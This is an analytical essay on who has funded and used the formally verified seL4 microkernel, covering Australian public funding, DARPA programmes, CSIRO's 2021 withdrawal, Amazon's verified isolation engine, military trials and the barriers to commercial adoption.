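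This is still a poor test of whether a verified kernel could have sold. Heiser lost a boardroom fight with the chief executive in 2010 and blames him for most of what went wrong. Customers also had to redesign the most critical parts of their products around a new kernel. Heiser thinks this takes at least five years (microkerneldude, *OK Labs Story Epilogue*, 2014), and OK Labs had seL4 for about two. A more patient company might have done better, although General Dynamics, which had far more money and many military customers, gave up exclusive control of seL4 in 2014 and closed the old OK Labs engineering office in Sydney the same year. The core engineers founded Cog Systems, which Heiser reports obtained a licence to sell the Microvisor, the kernel without a proof (*RIP Open Kernel Labs, Welcome Cog Systems*, 2014).

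### The companies that did pay

In 1994, a flaw in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor led the company to offer replacements and take a $475 million charge. A chip maker cannot repair a circuit by sending out new software. Intel later used formal verification for its arithmetic circuits, where correct behaviour is easy to specify because mathematics already defines it. Liability explains this case well, because the company that could have prevented the error had to pay for it.

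Facebook chose a much weaker guarantee for its phone apps. Its Infer tool analyses code automatically, and Fisher and colleagues report that it proves only that the code never follows a null pointer or fails to release resources such as memory. Infer checks a change in less than ten minutes, and programmers must deal with what it finds before the change can go in. It needs no specification from them and hardly delays a release, so it avoids the problems of both skills and speed.

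Amazon's cloud business has used formal methods since 2011, according to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015). At first its engineers mostly checked designs. They described how a group of computers should cooperate, and a program called a model checker searched the possible sequences of events for one that went wrong. This can reveal a bad design, but it does not prove that the final code follows the design. Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (2025) reports that many engineers found the first specification language, TLA+, hard to learn, so Amazon adopted P, an existing language closer to the way its programmers already think. The paper still lists the steep learning curve and the need for specialised expertise as the main barriers to using formal methods.

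Some companies paid for proofs because they wanted faster code. A buyer can measure speed, so the lemons problem does not arise. Amazon's engineers rewrote the code for RSA, a widely used encryption method, so that it ran up to 94% faster on one of the company's processors. Code this heavily optimised is easy to get wrong, so they used a proof assistant to show that it was still correct. Bernardi and colleagues report that CompCert, the verified compiler, let Airbus cut the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12%. Developers of flight software often switch off a compiler's optimisations for fear of introducing errors, and CompCert's proof gave Airbus a reason to use them.

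Green Hills, the rival kernel maker, sold to buyers who demanded certificates. Its kernel for military aircraft earned one at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria in 2008. The evaluation included proofs about a model of the kernel, but people checked by hand that the code matched the model. Heiser's market analysis lists Green Hills among the established suppliers to national-security customers, who bought few copies but gave suppliers high margins.

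### Amazon's own isolation proof

Amazon provides the strongest evidence against the claim that companies will not fund work like seL4. Its cloud runs many customers' virtual machines on the same computer, and a program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. Amazon moved the isolation code into a small component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and set out to prove it correct in Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant the seL4 team used. The component became generally available in June 2026, and InfoQ (2026) describes it as the first formally verified isolation of its kind in a major public cloud.

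Mulligan's *Nitro Isolation Engine* (2025) announced proofs of functional correctness, confidentiality and integrity, the main properties also proved for seL4. The models and proofs had 260,000 lines then and about 330,000 by the time Chong, Dockins and colleagues (2026) described them. Amazon Science calls the work "comparable in scale to seL4". Mulligan wrote that the proof of correctness covered "all operations", but Chong and colleagues list unfinished parts, including managing interrupts and some hardware devices. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026) says that the verified part covers starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and that the proofs assume the hardware and the compiler work correctly.

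Amazon had strong reasons to pay. A flaw that let one customer read another's data could damage its whole cloud business, so in the earlier example's terms its *v* was probably greater than *C*. It runs the software itself, so it did not have to persuade a sceptical buyer first. It could also assemble a team that hardly any other company could. Chong's co-authors include Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, and John Harrison, who developed the proof assistant HOL Light, also works at Amazon, as NWQuantum's *Isabelle/HOL* mentions.

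But Amazon's proof appeared sixteen years after seL4's and relied on Isabelle, which is free. Mulligan credits seL4 and two university projects, CertiKOS and SeKVM, as inspirations. Similarly, Leroy developed CompCert at INRIA, a French public research institute, before companies bought licences. Both cases fit the prediction that companies wait for somebody else to take the risk of the first proof.

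Companies sometimes share useful tools with their competitors. Amazon, for example, published the library it built for verifying code in Isabelle. Saidi writes that Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. Inspection would help customers judge Amazon's claims, but a pacemaker manufacturer could not build on the engine unless Amazon also let others use it.

### Undersupply or lack of demand?

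These companies did not fund the first full proof of a general-purpose component that anyone could use. This could be a market failure, or such proofs may not have been worth their cost. In the example, the public gains because the fifty companies together value the proof at $20 million. If they valued it at only $4 million, they would be right not to buy it, and a government that paid $6 million for it would waste $2 million.

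Nobody has measured the real figure for seL4. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that poor software quality cost the United States $2.41 trillion in 2022, but that total includes many failures that a correct kernel would not have prevented. *Formal Methods* says it is very difficult, "if not impossible", to put concrete numbers on the costs and benefits of such techniques. Amazon's decision shows that at least one company thought a proof of isolation worth buying for its own computers. It is much weaker evidence of the value of a shared kernel to thousands of smaller manufacturers, and the case for subsidizing one depends on that value.

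## Who has paid for seL4, from its start to 2026?

Australian governments paid for the first proof of seL4. American defence agencies later paid to extend the proofs and put the kernel into vehicles. Australia's national science agency withdrew in 2021, and since then security and defence agencies in Britain, Germany and the United States have paid for most of the new proofs whose sponsors are known. Companies have paid for a few proofs and otherwise spent their money on shared services and their own products.

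### The first proof came before DARPA's money

When seL4 became open source in July 2014, The Register reported that it came out of HACMS, and others repeated the mistake. Heiser objected on his blog, microkerneldude, that seL4 was several years older than HACMS and was "a main motivation" for it. The Register had corrected its article by the end of the month. The dates confirm that seL4 is older, since the team finished its proof in July 2009 and DARPA called for HACMS proposals in February 2012. This limits HACMS as a precedent, because DARPA began paying after the riskiest part of the work was over.

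NICTA, which the Australian government had set up around 2003, took that risk. Klein and colleagues state on the first page of their 2014 paper that the federal communications department and the Australian Research Council (ARC) funded NICTA. The team named the same two sources, and no American agency, in its 2009 acknowledgement. NICTA's support let the team work for five years on a problem that many people thought had no practical solution. Heiser told Computerworld in 2009 that several larger and much better funded teams had tried something similar and that none had yet succeeded. He later attributed the team's success to NICTA's tolerance of risk and to a group large enough to combine operating-system builders with proof experts.

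The earliest known American defence money for seL4 was a small grant from AOARD, the US Air Force's Asian research office. Andronick and Klein report in *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems* that it paid for 0.6 person-years of work, about a twentieth of the effort that had gone into the kernel's correctness proof. That proof already existed, and the grant paid for a first attempt to build on it. The researchers modelled the device described earlier, which connects a user to one of two secret networks at a time, and proved that the model never lets information pass between the networks. They left connecting the model to the device's code for later projects.

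HACMS brought in far more. Its $18 million aircraft project funded work on seL4 itself, extending the correctness proof to the Arm version that can host virtual machines. It also paid for drivers and additions to the kernel's specification, which Trustworthy Systems delivered in August 2013. DARPA followed HACMS with a programme called CASE. The same team worked there on designing security into a system from the start instead of adding it afterwards, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Thank you Collins, Bronze sponsor of the seL4 Summit 2025*.

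### Living from contract to contract

The Australian government stopped funding NICTA and merged it into CSIRO, where it became part of Data61. Some of the group's own accounts date the merger to 2015 and others to 2016. Most of what is publicly known about the next few years comes from Heiser, who wrote *A Story of Betrayal* (microkerneldude, 2022) after a long fight with Data61's managers. He says that documents and witnesses support his facts, but his account is angry and gives only one side.

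Research contracts start and stop at irregular times, but people with rare skills need steady salaries. HACMS and several other projects were due to end in early 2017, and the group had saved money to cover the gap in funding. Heiser writes that CSIRO's managers took these reserves after the merger, then cited the coming gap as a reason for cuts. Many members had fixed-term jobs because outside contracts paid for them, so managers could shrink the group by not renewing those jobs. The core seL4 team lost more than a quarter of its staff in a year. In April 2017, the head of the DARPA office responsible for HACMS wrote to Data61 asking it not to cut the group's funding, but the request had little effect.

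New contracts arrived later that year, and Heiser planned to take a large one to the University of New South Wales (UNSW), where he was a professor. Data61 then agreed to better conditions, and in return he promised to offer it any outside funding it was eligible to receive.

That promise cost the group funding in 2020. The ARC had granted only about two thirds of the money requested for the group's research on time protection, the defence against timing channels, and AOARD offered to cover part of the difference. Heiser took the AOARD grant to CSIRO, as he had agreed, and in October 2020 AOARD extended it for a second year. CSIRO accepted the money but returned it a few weeks later. According to Heiser, CSIRO also refused to pass the grant to UNSW, and in March 2021 it dismissed his formal complaint.

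By then the group was shrinking again. *The seL4 Report* (Heiser, 2022) counts 38 people in January 2020 and 26 a year later. In April 2021, the leaders of the proof work left to found Proofcraft.

### Why CSIRO withdrew

In May 2021, Data61 told the remaining members that it would disband the group. The decision was part of a restructuring that put up to 70 jobs at risk and created about 100 new ones, mostly for a new strategy centred on AI. InnovationAus reported that the federal budget that month had included $124 million for AI, and iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS* adds that $50 million of new money was for a national AI centre inside Data61.

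CSIRO gave several reasons. A spokesperson said that formal methods were "a mature area of technology" and were well supported elsewhere. CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, told a Senate committee on 3 June that it was hard to see how Australia could build an industry on mature, open-source software, and that AI offered a greater national benefit. InnovationAus reported that CSIRO had concluded that creating a company around seL4 was "not really feasible in Australia". CSIRO also told the unions that Data61 would leave fields that lacked one or more of critical mass, cutting-edge science and market demand.

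Heiser answered these claims in a series of posts. In *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done*, on the microkerneldude blog, he compared calling seL4 finished with declaring combustion engines a solved problem once one had powered a car. He listed research that still needed money, including proofs for multicore processors and guarantees about timing. The later record supports him on this point, since in May 2021 there was no finished proof for 64-bit Arm or for the mixed-criticality version, and the multicore kernel still has none.

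Heiser also disputed that the work had nothing to do with AI. In *There's more to it, Dr Marshall!* (microkerneldude, 2021), he pointed to the HACMS vehicles and to companies that wanted seL4 to protect self-driving cars. A senator had asked Marshall what CSIRO was spending to keep such cars safe from hackers. CSIRO's written answer listed eight kinds of project but no amounts, and Heiser thought at most two of the eight were loosely relevant. But he accepted that managers were entitled to choose their research strategy, and that CSIRO could reasonably prefer research on AI to research on the systems underneath it, however good the systems research was.

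microkerneldude's *Dishonest and Contradictory* (2021) argues that CSIRO could not consistently claim both that seL4 lacked market demand and that it had good support elsewhere. These statements conflict only if the outside support came from paying customers. It could also have come from universities and foreign governments, as much of it later did. The same post discloses that an outside review of Data61's science had criticised groups for living off past work. Heiser thought some of this was aimed at his group, and complained that managers had told its leader to talk only about past impact.

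Marshall's remark about national benefit deserves a more serious answer than it got. Suppose an open-source proof costs $6 million and is worth $20 million to the world, but only $2 million of that goes to Australia. Australia would lose $4 million by paying for the proof alone, even though the world as a whole would gain $14 million. Each country therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay, like the fifty companies in the earlier example. Heiser replied that seL4 had already led to several Australian companies and that Australia's defence department was funding a project to protect critical infrastructure with it. If so, Australia's share of the benefit was larger than CSIRO assumed, though neither side published an estimate.

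Marshall was wrong that nobody could build a company on seL4 in Australia. Proofcraft was already seven weeks old when he testified, and it celebrated its fifth anniversary in April 2026. But most of its known funding comes from foreign governments, so its survival is weak evidence of the kind of commercial industry he had in mind. He also regretted that no royalties came from a technology in two billion phones, but that technology was L4, an older, unverified kernel, not seL4.

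### The rescue

UNSW's computer science school offered to pay the group until the end of 2021, which Heiser called "a very important buffer" in iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline*. The article also mentions reports that the Chinese car maker Li Auto and Singapore's science agency had shown interest in taking over the team. One partner cancelled a project worth millions of dollars after paying most of the money, and the others moved their contracts to UNSW.

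By January 2022 the group had 22 people, nine of them new. Ten former members had moved to other organisations that worked on seL4, and another ten had left the project. Heiser called the episode "a near-death experience for seL4" and thought that without UNSW's help the team would have dispersed completely. The code and proofs would have remained online, but few people had experience repairing the proofs after a change to the kernel.

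In microkerneldude's *TS in 2022* (2022), Heiser wrote that he had raised more research money in the ten months since the announcement than in any previous year, most of it from governments. He proposed a new split in which industry would pay to develop seL4 and put it into products, and public money would pay for research. Proofs of new kernel features don't fit neatly into either category, because they are too demanding to count as routine development but often too familiar to count as new research once researchers know the method.

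### What each funder has bought

Four of the seL4 Foundation's six founding members were companies. CSIRO (2020), then still a supporter, described the Foundation's purpose as "funding and steering the future evolution of seL4". In June 2021, shortly after CSIRO's announcement, the Foundation had only about $74,000 available (seL4 Foundation, 2021). The electric-car maker NIO joined that month as a Premium Member, which cost $100,000 a year.

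With more members paying, the Foundation could buy some proof work. The seL4 Foundation's *Minutes of the 8th Meeting of the seL4 Board* (2022) show $176,000 for verification in that year's budget of about $470,000, not counting its annual conference. Of the verification money, $100,000 was to start the proof connecting the C code of the mixed-criticality version to its design. The board left three larger items to donors: finishing that proof, verifying the 64-bit Arm version and verifying the multicore version. Two board members, Andronick and Klein, ran Proofcraft, which would do the work, and they declared a conflict of interest. Such conflicts are hard to avoid because so few people can do this work.

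A donation from XCalibyte, a member company of the seL4 Foundation, paid for the framework of the mixed-criticality proof, which sets out the theorems needed for about 500 C functions, according to the Foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation*. The Foundation then had to look for more money to finish the proof.

HENSOLDT Cyber, a Munich firm that was combining seL4 with its own RISC-V processor, is the clearest case of a company buying a whole proof. It paid for the Sydney group's proof, completed in 2021, that the compiled kernel on RISC-V matches the C code. The integrity proof for the same processor design followed two months later, funded by the ARC. Trustworthy Systems' *News* (2021) thanks both funders.

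Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had been evaluating seL4 and working with defence companies to use it, joined the Foundation in 2022 and began funding the UNSW group. The money was meant to make seL4 usable in more complex computers than the small embedded ones it had mainly served, according to UNSW (2022). Proofcraft credits the NCSC's continued support for completing the isolation proofs on 64-bit Arm in August 2026. The NCSC also pays for work on multicore verification, on making seL4 easier to use and on the project's website, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Minutes of the 12th Meeting of the seL4 Board* (2024).

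Germany's Cyberagentur, a government agency that funds high-risk cybersecurity research, signed five contracts in January 2025 for a programme on verified computing. Two of them involve seL4. Kry10 holds one, with Proofcraft as a subcontractor, and the Munich company PlanV holds the other, with UNSW as a subcontractor (Cyberagentur, 2025). Proofcraft is using its share to extend the proofs to a computer that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each processor core. UNSW's project also includes further development of seL4, according to Cyberagentur's *Secure systems*.

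DARPA funded work on seL4 again through PROVERS, a programme that aims to make verification less dependent on experts. Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, leads a team called INSPECTA, which divides the work among seven organisations (Collins Aerospace, 2024). Proofcraft is making the kernel proofs more general, so that they cover more machines and are more robust to changes. UNSW is developing automatic verification for Microkit, a toolkit for building systems on seL4, and for the components of LionsOS, its seL4-based operating system. The University of Kansas is working on using AI to repair broken proofs. PROVERS has already funded the large increase in the number of Arm platforms with a verified kernel, and it is now funding Proofcraft to port the mixed-criticality proof from RISC-V to 64-bit Arm.

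| Funder | Main results for seL4 |
|---|---|
| NICTA, with Australian public money | first proof of functional correctness (2009) |
| US Air Force (AOARD) | security proof for a model of a two-network device; part of the time protection research |
| DARPA, through HACMS | correctness proof for the Arm version that hosts virtual machines |
| Australian Research Council | integrity proof on RISC-V (2021); time protection research |
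| HENSOLDT Cyber | check of the compiled kernel on RISC-V (2021) |
| UNSW | salaries for the second half of 2021 |
| seL4 Foundation and XCalibyte | start and framework of the mixed-criticality proof |
| NCSC | confidentiality proof on 64-bit Arm (2026); multicore work |
| Cyberagentur | proofs for one kernel per core (under way); other development of seL4 |
| DARPA, through PROVERS | proofs for more Arm platforms; mixed-criticality proof on 64-bit Arm (under way) |

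Some money has come from elsewhere. In 2022 the UNSW group was also working with the United Arab Emirates and the Swiss company Neutrality on uses of seL4. That December, Google gave the university money for research on a secure general-purpose operating system, according to Trustworthy Systems.

### Who pays for upkeep?

The seL4 Foundation's membership income fell from a forecast of $336,700 for 2024 (seL4 Foundation, 2024) to about $250,000 for 2025. The Foundation's *DRAFT Minutes of the 14th Meeting of the seL4 Board* (2025) set out spending of $429,520 for 2026. This includes $120,000 for the annual conference, $144,000 for the chief executive and a coordinator, and $140,000 for contractors who test code, review changes and help users. Nearly all the rest is for computers and contingencies. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 budget has a line for proofs.

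Even if the Foundation had spent all $250,000 of its 2025 dues on proofs, it would have paid for only one to two person-years of work at the salaries implied by the early cost estimates. The correctness proof of the original kernel took eleven person-years, and the reply-capability change alone took about one.

The seL4 Foundation belonged to the Linux Foundation, so every company that joined it had to join both, and few had any other reason to join the Linux Foundation. The seL4 Foundation's leaders blamed its trouble with membership partly on this rule. In November 2025, they set up a separate Swiss association, seL4 International, to replace the seL4 Foundation. A company with up to 20 employees now pays about $3,000 a year instead of $8,000, according to seL4 International (2025). The leaders expected a moderate rise in income, most of which would go towards replacing services that the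 Linux Foundation had provided. Governments pay no dues under the association's membership agreement, so the NCSC and Cyberagentur support seL4 through contracts with the people who do the work.

The mixed-criticality version is a good test of whether users will pay for a shared proof. Car makers have an obvious use for it, and several had joined the Foundation by 2021. In Heiser's comparison of budgets for 2022, a planned consortium of car companies had 82% of the total, his own group at UNSW had 14% and the Foundation had 4%. The industry evidently had money for software built on seL4. But members' dues and one donation covered only the early stages of the proof, and INSPECTA, which DARPA funded, made verifying this version one of its aims. Proofcraft finished the RISC-V proof in June 2026, more than four years after the Foundation had budgeted for starting work on the C code.

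Free riding would explain this pattern, but the companies may also have been content with the unproved version, as Qualcomm was with L4. The budgets don't show which explanation is right, and they leave out private contracts. Heiser guessed in 2022 that defence and industry projects he knew nothing about were probably far larger than everything in his comparison, and some of their money may have paid for unpublished proofs. Companies also contribute labour, since most people who submit changes to seL4 seem to do so as part of their jobs.

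According to the public record, private users pay for their own products, for general support of the code and occasionally for a proof one of them needs. Governments still pay for most of the shared proofs on new processors, for multicore verification, for time protection and for tools that make proofs easier to repair.

It also matters which parts of government pay. CSIRO was looking for industries that Australia could build, and it withdrew its support. The NCSC, DARPA and the US Air Force need to protect their own computers or those of their allies and suppliers, so they can justify paying for a proof by its value to them, even if everyone else uses it for free. Amazon similarly paid to verify the isolation of its own cloud. For a government that wanted proofs mainly to benefit the wider public, the closest model is NICTA, whose funders stopped paying for it within seven years of its greatest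 success.

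## Who uses the results, and what has limited their use?

By late 2026, seL4 was running in some deployed systems, mainly for governments that disclose little about them. Most other publicly known uses were prototypes, trials or products whose makers named no customers. The US armed forces had tried formal methods in scattered projects since HACMS, and DARPA was running a campaign to spread them. This work's influence on other researchers and on product rules is easier to trace.

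### The open-source release

General Dynamics and NICTA released the kernel's code and proofs in July 2014 under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (Paganini, 2014, *seL4, Hack-proof DARPA-derived micro kernel goes open source tomorrow*). Anyone may use, change and sell software under this licence, but a company that supplies customers with a changed version must also offer them its source code. June Andronick, then at NICTA, recommended the kernel to makers of critical systems such as pacemakers and cars.

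The release made seL4 free but also made use of it hard to measure. A manufacturer no longer needs the owner's permission, so it has no reason to announce that it uses the kernel, and defence contractors are often not allowed to. The public record therefore probably misses some users, and it includes many projects that may never have become products.

### Military trials and systems in service

In its final phase, HACMS attempted what defence researchers call "transition", the step from a research programme to systems in use. Fisher recounts that researchers began working with other vehicles and outside partners in this phase. The Army robot and the convoy truck described earlier both ran on seL4 by April 2017. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* reports that the agency later applied HACMS tools to satellites. DARPA calls these projects successful but does not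 report that any of the vehicles or satellites went into service with the new software, so they are best counted as trials.

In 2024 the Army used formal methods to protect a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. The test was part of Assured Micropatching, a DARPA programme for repairing software whose source code is no longer available. *CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) reports that hackers who had broken into the vehicle's systems could not make it do anything its operator had not approved. All three writers worked with DARPA, two of them as Army officers, and they described such successes as "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services".

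They were urging the Army to do more, so they had a reason to stress how little it had done. But *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, 2025) also reported limited adoption, although some of DARPA's tools had reached established Pentagon programmes.

Forrest Shull, a Pentagon official responsible for advanced computing and software, gives a larger figure. His slides, *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), count "over 20 successful transitions" to programmes that buy equipment for the armed forces, but do not list them. The count covers all of DARPA's work on formal methods, not only seL4, and some of the transitions may be modest. For example, DARPA names NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the National Archives among the users of its newer tools, which include software for generating safe parsers. Parsers are the code that reads incoming files and messages.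 A safe parser closes off a common route of attack, but adopting one is a much smaller commitment than rebuilding a vehicle's software on a new kernel.

### Congress and DARPA's campaign

According to Fisher, section 1657(c)(3) of the defence authorisation act for 2019 required the Defense Department to study formal programming languages and the tools that HACMS and similar programmes had developed. It did not require anyone to buy or use the tools. In its report on the bill for 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee went further and directed the department to write a strategy for moving DARPA's formal methods research into production, which suggests that the earlier study had not led to wide use. When Shull presented the strategy in May 2026, it was still marked "pre-decisional", and Shull used the last slides to ask the audience what the strategy was missing.

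DARPA began its own campaign in February 2025. Kathleen Fisher, who then ran the agency's Information Innovation Office, complained of "learned helplessness" in the Defense Department. She said officials had come to regard software flaws as unavoidable and were paying billions of dollars to fix them after attacks.

The campaign centres on demonstration projects called capstones. DARPA and one of the armed services jointly fund each project, which lasts about 24 months. According to DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, the projects are meant to measure how much security the tools add and how much money, time and expertise they require. The findings will go into a guide for other programmes.

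The first capstone, which the Air Force announced in June 2025, concerns the MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone made by General Atomics. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* reports that engineers will run the tools on past versions of the drone's software over two years to find out whether they detect more flaws than conventional testing. Old versions are suitable presumably because engineers already know some of the flaws that testers missed. But analysing old code does not by itself protect the drones now flying, and the Air Force announced no plan to run them on seL4.

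DARPA planned three more capstones, one each with the Army, the Navy and a joint team from NASA and the Space Force. In September 2025 the Army was still considering whether its capstone should cover a whole line of purchases instead of a single vehicle. DARPA also created an accelerator that gives defence contractors seed money to work with makers of formal methods tools. Each 18-month project includes a red-team attack before the tools are applied and another afterwards, as in HACMS.

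Neither DARPA nor the services appear to have published results from any of these projects by late 2026. Under Shull's timetable, the capstones run until 2028. Shull also says a 2025 Pentagon assessment of one product found benefits for cost, quality and schedule, but gives no figures. So far the campaign has produced projects, draft guidance and a draft strategy.

The guidance may steer most buyers towards weaker guarantees than seL4's. Shull proposes five levels, each with something a contractor would have to deliver:

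1. a description of the system's structure, which a tool extracts from the software
2. a description of every valid input at every interface
3. a certificate that the software is memory-safe
4. models of the system, with proofs of stated properties
5. specifications of functional correctness, with proofs of security against defined threats.

Only the fifth level resembles what the Sydney group did for seL4. Shull thinks many programmes could benefit from the lighter practices, and in the same month DARPA's *RFI* (2026) asked for outside advice on such levels. Starting with the lower levels is sensible because full proofs are expensive, but the campaign could then succeed without creating much demand for another proof like seL4's.

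### Commercial products

When the seL4 Foundation started in April 2020, Help Net Security's *seL4 creates open source foundation to enable more secure computing systems* named two "major adopters". One was HENSOLDT Cyber, the Munich firm that later paid for the proof of the compiled kernel on RISC-V. The other was Ghost Locomotion, a Californian company that was developing a self-driving system for ordinary cars and used seL4 to keep them safe. Ghost shut down in 2024. CSIRO, another founding member, had dropped its seL4 research group in 2021. Of the four founding companies, only the engineering firm DornerWorks presented at the seL4 summit in September 2026.

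That summit is the best recent guide to who uses the kernel. It was the first to devote a full day to applications and real-world systems, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Program* (2026). The table sorts the main projects in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) by how far they had progressed.

| Developer or user | Use | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
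| NCSC and industrial partners | security products and systems | in service, number undisclosed |
| Unnamed customer of DornerWorks | system with an Ethernet driver that Galois verified | in service |
| Kry10 | operating system for connected devices | product, with systems being built for unnamed customers |
| NIO | SkyOS, software for electric cars | product line, extent of seL4's use unclear |
| Institute for Defense Analyses | screen that shows a network of different sensitivity | built, no reported use in service |
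| MIT Lincoln Laboratory and US Air Force Research Laboratory | satellite software | in development |
| DornerWorks | Throwbot 3, a small robot that police and soldiers throw into buildings | demonstration |
| Trusted Science and Technology | Army ground vehicles | proof of concept |
| Collins Aerospace | Rapid Edge, a mission system | research trial under PROVERS |
| ABB | control of energy and transport equipment | evaluation |

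The NCSC's claim is the most convincing. The agency first examined seL4 in 2016, and ten years later it could describe several deployed projects. It has also paid for proofs, so it has a stake in the kernel's reputation, but a security agency that spends its own money on something it uses is more credible than a company with a product to sell.

NIO, as a car maker, could put the kernel into far more machines than an intelligence agency would. Its summary of SkyOS covers everything from the hypervisor up to the software between the operating system and the applications, but does not state which parts rely on seL4 or how many cars contain them. More than 275 million cars run QNX, a commercial microkernel, according to a Fraunhofer researcher at the same summit. Car makers have evidently been willing to buy microkernels in large numbers without a proof like seL4's.

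There is no good public evidence of seL4 in phones. The seL4 Foundation's *Next summit will be in Vancouver! Meet its co-chairs* introduces Lucy Fletcher, an Apple engineer who works on L4 microkernels, but L4 is a family of kernels, most of which have not been formally verified. Foundation membership isn't good evidence either, because a company can join without shipping seL4. The Foundation has also put off updating its public member list until it finishes moving to its Swiss association.

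### Influence on research and rules

Amazon's isolation engine is the most important later work that drew on seL4. In June 2025, DARPA's deputy director, Rob McHenry, claimed more broadly to Air & Space Forces Magazine that Amazon had taken "early technology coming out of the HACMS program" and spread it through its operations. Given the dates, this could be true of particular tools, but Amazon was using formal methods before HACMS started, and its isolation engine also drew on university research. Amazon's work is therefore better evidence for the value of public research in general than for the value of HACMS.

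European law may soon give proofs a more direct commercial value. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital parts and will apply in full from December 2027. Standards bodies are writing detailed supporting standards, and authorities will presume that a product that follows the relevant standard complies with the law. The draft standard for operating systems did not originally mention formal verification, so a company with a verified kernel would have had to produce weaker evidence as well, such as results from a tool that looks for memory errors the proof had already ruled out.

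Andronick submitted three additions, which recognise proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality as ways to reduce security risks. The standard's drafters had accepted all three by September 2026, though they had not finished the text. Andronick runs Proofcraft, which would gain from the change, but the problem she identified was real. If the additions stay in the final text, manufacturers will still be able to comply with the law in other ways, and those that use a verified kernel will get credit for it.

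### The missing software around the kernel

A company that switches from Linux to seL4 still needs drivers, a file system, networking and other components, most of which Linux would have provided. The Sydney group is building these parts in LionsOS and a driver framework, which Heiser's *Trustworthy Systems R&D update* still described in 2025 as work to be matured. Even starting the kernel can be awkward. Developers fix the memory layout when they compile seL4 for Arm boards, but Arm servers report their layout only when they switch on.

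Galois's work on the Ethernet driver shows how much effort a single driver can take. The hardware resembled an older Intel device, and the project had too little time and money to write a new driver in the languages the Sydney group recommends, so the engineers verified the existing C code with CN, a tool from the University of Cambridge. They had to reconstruct a model of the device from Intel's data sheet and write simplified stand-ins for the kernel calls. A proof like this depends on the data sheet, which may contain mistakes, as the HACMS engineers found. Liam Murphy's group at the University of New South Wales avoids the problem by deriving the specification from the circuit design, but this works only because the design is open.

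Developers can use Linux's drivers by running Linux in a virtual machine on seL4, as in the first step of the HACMS retrofit. The satellite project is taking the same approach. The old flight software first runs whole inside a virtual machine, and engineers then transfer its applications one at a time. They have a working system at every stage and can launch before the transfer is finished.

The Army vehicle project's robots use ROS, a popular set of robotics software that normally runs on Linux. The project must either keep a cut-down Linux on top of seL4, which preserves more of the existing software, or move ROS directly onto seL4, which removes Linux but requires engineers to trace what each application depends on and drop features such as visualisation. ABB's case is harder because several teams wrote its control software over decades for different operating systems. ABB wants to update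 the less critical parts often, as the new European law requires, without having the safety functions certified again each time. Isolation suits this, but someone first has to separate the functions.

### Certification, skills and cores

A panel at the 2026 summit described a deadlock over certification. Companies will not invest in maturing formal verification until there is a market for it, the market will not grow until authorities require it, and authorities will not require it until it is mature. Aviation's software rules already allow formal methods, under a supplement that Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace helped write. Permission alone has not been enough, and Cofer was on the panel discussing how to break the deadlock.

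Regulators also have to judge whole products. Kry10 has written a manual for building safety-critical systems on its operating system. Such a manual has to cover cases like a machine that must stop when a person comes too near. seL4 can keep the machine's other software from corrupting the program that stops it, but seL4's proof does not show that the sensor detects the person or that the stop signal reaches the motor. The manufacturer still has to produce evidence for both.

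Shull lists a lack of experts in government and industry among the obstacles, and DARPA acknowledges a steep learning curve and unpolished tools. The Trusted Computing Center of Excellence, an American non-profit organisation that promotes seL4, knows of no university curriculum designed to prepare students for this work. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, who previously led the British government's formal methods team, considers the remaining obstacles "largely self-inflicted" and blames researchers who promised too much and did not support customers after the first trial.

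Shull adds that buyers wrongly believe formal methods are prohibitively expensive and slow. They may be wrong about parser generators, or about reusing a kernel that someone else has proved, but until recently they were right about new proofs on the scale of seL4's. Proof can also take too long for the Pentagon's newer rules for buying software, which more than 80 programmes follow. Those rules require a working release at least once a year, and the larger changes to seL4 have needed years of proof.

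Many buyers rule out seL4 immediately because it has no verified multicore kernel. The existing, unverified multicore version uses a lock that lets only one core run kernel code at a time. Researchers in Sydney found that the lock makes critical operations take around 50% longer. These operations are so short that taking and releasing the lock becomes a large part of the total time.

Running a separate kernel on each core avoids the lock, but system designers then have to rethink how they move threads between cores and divide memory. Riverside Research, an American non-profit laboratory, has built a prototype in which one core runs the only kernel and the others forward their requests to it. Neither alternative has a finished proof.

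### Did military buyers create a civilian industry?

One hope for HACMS was that military orders would support a first generation of suppliers, who could then sell to civilian customers. Galois says the programme was a catalyst for two companies it spun out, Tangram Flex and ExistX. DornerWorks has built expertise in seL4 that it could sell to anyone. But its projects at the 2026 summit that had known users were for satellites, under a contract from the Space Force's innovation office, and for a robot used by soldiers and police.

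DARPA's campaign suggests that the hope has mostly not come true. Eight years after HACMS ended, the agency was still trying to "kickstart" a market and offering contractors seed money to enter it. Military orders may do little to prepare suppliers for civilian markets. Each vehicle needs its own integration work, so a supplier can stay in business by billing for engineers' time, without developing a product that a manufacturer could buy off the shelf.

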